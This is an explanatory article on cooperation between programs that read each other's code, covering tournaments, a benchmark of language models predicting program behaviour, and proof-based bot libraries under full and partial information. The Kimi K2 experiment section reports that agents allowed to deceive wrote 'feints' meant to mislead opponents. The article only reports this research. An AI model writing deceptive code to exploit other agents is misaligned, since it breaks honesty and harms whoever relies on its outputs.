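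Filan took part in a later tournament of short JavaScript programs on the prediction market site Manifold. Many of the programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained text announcing that it would cooperate. Filan concedes that this doesn't quite make sense, since a defector can include the same text, but thinks such checks can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation.

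The Manifold rules also allowed each person to submit three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit two programs that cooperated only with the third, and bet on the third. A program can thus win such a contest without cooperating with anyone else's program.

Every program in the 2013 tournament received its opponent's exact code, but at least one misread it. An entry by nshepperd, loosely based on PrudentBot, crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's "eval" command. Eval is the usual way to run another program's code, so the entry failed against opponents that tried to simulate it. Rereading the code would not have helped, because the bug was in the entry itself and would have caused the same crash every time.

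### How well language models read programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures reading errors separately from strategy. Its benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A language model reads each program and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then run the program to check the prediction.

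Each model is tested on three versions of the code: the original, one with no comments and uninformative names for the strategies, and one with every name replaced by a meaningless string. These changes don't affect what the programs do, so a model that understood the programs perfectly would score the same on all three versions.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names replaced |
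|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, reasoning step by step | 83.0% | 80.1% | 75.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, answering directly | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the effect of replacing names minor. It was minor on average and for the best models, but Qwen 2.5 Coder lost almost 19 percentage points when it answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning improved the results of every model they tested both with and without it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

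The scores combine false alarms and misses. If both rates were 12 per cent, in line with o4-mini's best result, two programs that relied on such readings would each earn 2.76 in the game used here, and a player who switched to DefectBot would earn 1.36. An error rate of 12 per cent is well below the 40 per cent at which cooperation stops being an equilibrium.

This calculation is optimistic for two reasons. An average over 239 existing programs doesn't show how often the model would miss a defector written to fool it. The question is also easier than the one a player needs to answer, because a program can cooperate with a constant cooperator and still defect against the player reading it.

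Models did worse on programs that use random numbers, but not all of these errors are misreadings, because even a perfect reader would sometimes predict the wrong result. For example, a program that cooperates with 90 per cent probability in each round has only a 35 per cent chance of cooperating in all ten.

### What language models write

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games. Two agents each wrote a program, the programs played ten rounds, and the agents then saw the results and wrote new programs. Each run repeated this cycle ten times, and each pairing had ten runs. An agent could study its opponent's previous program, and its own program could read the opponent's current code during play.

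This experiment concerns opponent diversity. All the programs came from one model, but they varied because the agents had three different sets of instructions. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and the rest were allowed to deceive where it helped.

All three types of agent generally earned the most when paired with a cooperative agent. Deceptive agents took some advantage of cooperative ones but did not substantially outperform their opponents. Only deceptive agents wrote feints with any frequency. These were programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. The study doesn't measure how often feints caused a misreading, so it doesn't show how well they work.

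The programs read each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. Reading code therefore contributed little to any cooperation in the later rounds. The agents writing the programs still adapted to each other, since the researchers classified only 9.9 per cent of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's earlier code. But the opponent could have replaced that code by the time the new program ran.

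The main results are payoffs, which don't show how often the programs cooperated. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An average of 2.5 per round could mean that both players cooperated in three-quarters of the rounds and both defected in the rest, or that they took turns exploiting each other.

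Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which a type of agent becomes more common when it earns more than average (replicator dynamics). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, including those that belong to the opponent, plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix.

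### Eight programs that know their opponents

Duclaux and colleagues study a fixed library of eight programs, first with full information and then with partial information. The full-information case tests robustness to varied opponents. They prove what each pair of programs does instead of running them, because the programs' proof searches would take too long.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
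| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with either CooperateBot or a naive simulator |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
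| CUPOD | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects against it |

None of the eight randomises, so the library doesn't include the ε-grounded FairBot. The payoffs are each 1 lower than in the game used here, which doesn't affect the equilibria. Those below are converted to match the rest of the text.

Players can also choose at random among the programs. The equilibria then fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate always, 11 times out of 18, or never. The fully cooperative equilibria use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, which all cooperate with one another. In each, both players choose DupocBot at least one time in nine.

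The one-in-nine limit follows from how the other programs exploit the set. Compared with cooperating, DefectBot gains 1 against CooperateBot and loses 2 against either of the other two, so it profits if the opponent chooses CooperateBot more than two-thirds of the time. OBot gains 1 against TitForTatBot and loses 2 against DupocBot, so it profits if TitForTatBot is more than twice as common as DupocBot. If CooperateBot takes its maximum share of 2/3, DupocBot must make up at least a third of the remaining third, which is one-ninth of the total.

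Duclaux and colleagues also ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations. Every run ended in full cooperation, and all three cooperative programs survived in 955 of them.

### Adding programs that target DupocBot

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other libraries, again with full information, to check how much the results depend on the choice of opponents. They found the same three rates of mutual cooperation in each.

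| Library | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CUPOD | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten programs, with two "trolls" added | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs, with CIMCIC and DIMDID also added | 100% |

Each troll cooperates with every program except one, which it recognises by its exact code. DupocTrollBot defects against DupocBot, and CupodTrollBot against CUPOD. DupocTrollBot helps DefectBot in particular, because DefectBot earns 4 against it while DupocBot earns 1. In 23 of the 1,000 populations, every program was still defecting when the simulation ended.

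DIMDID defects if it can prove that its own defection implies the opponent's. The important addition in the last library is CIMCIC, which treats all eight original programs as DupocBot does. DupocTrollBot looks for DupocBot's text, so it cooperates with CIMCIC. This gives the population a second conditional cooperator, one that DupocTrollBot doesn't punish. This result is a small demonstration that having several cooperative designs can protect cooperation against an opponent that targets one of them.

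### Varying what the programs know

In the partial-information experiment, Duclaux and colleagues adapt all eight programs in the same way as TauDupocBot. Each program cooperates if the total probability of the candidate opponents it would accept is at least α, the caution parameter.

Candidates more similar to the real opponent get higher probabilities. For behavioural signals, the distance between two candidates is the number of the eight programs they treat differently. For syntactic signals, it is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. A candidate's probability is proportional to exp(−d/T), where d is its distance from the real opponent and a larger T blurs the signal more.

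To compare the two kinds of signal, the researchers calculate a transparency level t, the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent that one random draw from these probabilities would remove on average. At t = 0 the program learns nothing, and at t = 1 it knows exactly which program it faces. At t = 0.48, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as if three programs were equally likely.

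For example, behavioural signals with T = 1 give a transparency of about 0.54. A program facing DupocBot then receives a distribution that puts 67 per cent on DupocBot, 9 per cent each on TitForTatBot, OBot and CUPOD, and small amounts on the rest. The candidates that DupocBot cooperates with total 77 per cent, so two adapted DupocBots always cooperate if α is 0.7 and always defect if α is 0.8. If the opponent is DefectBot, the total is only 4 per cent. These figures come from applying the definitions to the published outcomes.

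The researchers tested transparency in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. Syntactic signals support cooperation at lower transparency than behavioural signals do when α is 0.7 or less, but the reverse is true when α is 0.8 or 0.9.

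The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At t = 0.48, full cooperation is an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it, even though mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, populations cycle among several programs, and both players cooperate about 20 per cent of the time.

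### TitForTatBot takes over from DupocBot

At α = 0.8 and t = 0.54, two DupocBots would defect against each other, but full cooperation is still an equilibrium. The published outcomes and definitions show that a pair of TitForTatBots sustains it.

With full information this pair isn't an equilibrium, because TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot and OBot defects. With the blurred signal, OBot looks partly like DefectBot, since the two behave differently against only one of the eight programs. The programs TitForTatBot would cooperate with then have a total probability of 76 per cent. This is below the 80 per cent threshold, so TitForTatBot defects against OBot. Against its own copy the total is 86 per cent, so it still cooperates.

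DupocBot causes the threshold at 0.48. When the signal is slightly more blurred, DupocBot is too uncertain about TitForTatBot to cooperate with it, but TitForTatBot still cooperates with DupocBot. A player facing TitForTatBot can then earn 4 by submitting DupocBot, so the equilibrium fails.

Losing information can thus make a cooperative program safer against one opponent and easier for another to exploit. So the results with full information don't show which program will sustain cooperation when information is partial. Duclaux and colleagues ran their checks with other libraries only at full transparency, so those checks don't settle this either.

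### An open question about proof lengths

Two outcomes in the eight-program library depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths that also affects PrudentBot. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot has to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails. The same problem arises with EBot.

The main results assume that DupocBot doesn't find these proofs and so defects against both programs. If it finds them, it cooperates with both. Finding them makes little difference with full information, since 95.9 per cent of populations still reach full cooperation.

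The caution level matters more with partial information. Full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. The single sharp threshold therefore depends on the assumption about proof lengths, and Duclaux and colleagues claim it only under that assumption.

### Blurred signals are not random errors

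The experiment tests coarse reading rather than random misreading. A program receives the same probabilities every time it faces the same opponent, and the real opponent always has the highest probability because its distance from itself is zero. A program that acted on the most probable candidate would therefore identify every opponent at any transparency t above 0. For example, two DupocBots using this rule would cooperate even at t = 0.01.

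The library contains no such program. The thresholds show how much transparency these eight programs need when they add up probabilities, not how much information cooperation needs in general. They could be quite different in a larger library, or if players could write new programs after seeing the signals.

Random errors would also produce a different pattern. Suppose each DupocBot received a single candidate, drawn from the same probabilities, and treated it as the real opponent. At t = 0.54, it would cooperate with its copy 77 per cent of the time and with DefectBot 4 per cent of the time. By the payoff formula, two DupocBots would earn 2.54 each, and a player who switched to DefectBot would earn 1.12. As transparency increased, the two DupocBots would cooperate gradually more often, instead of changing from never to always at a single level.
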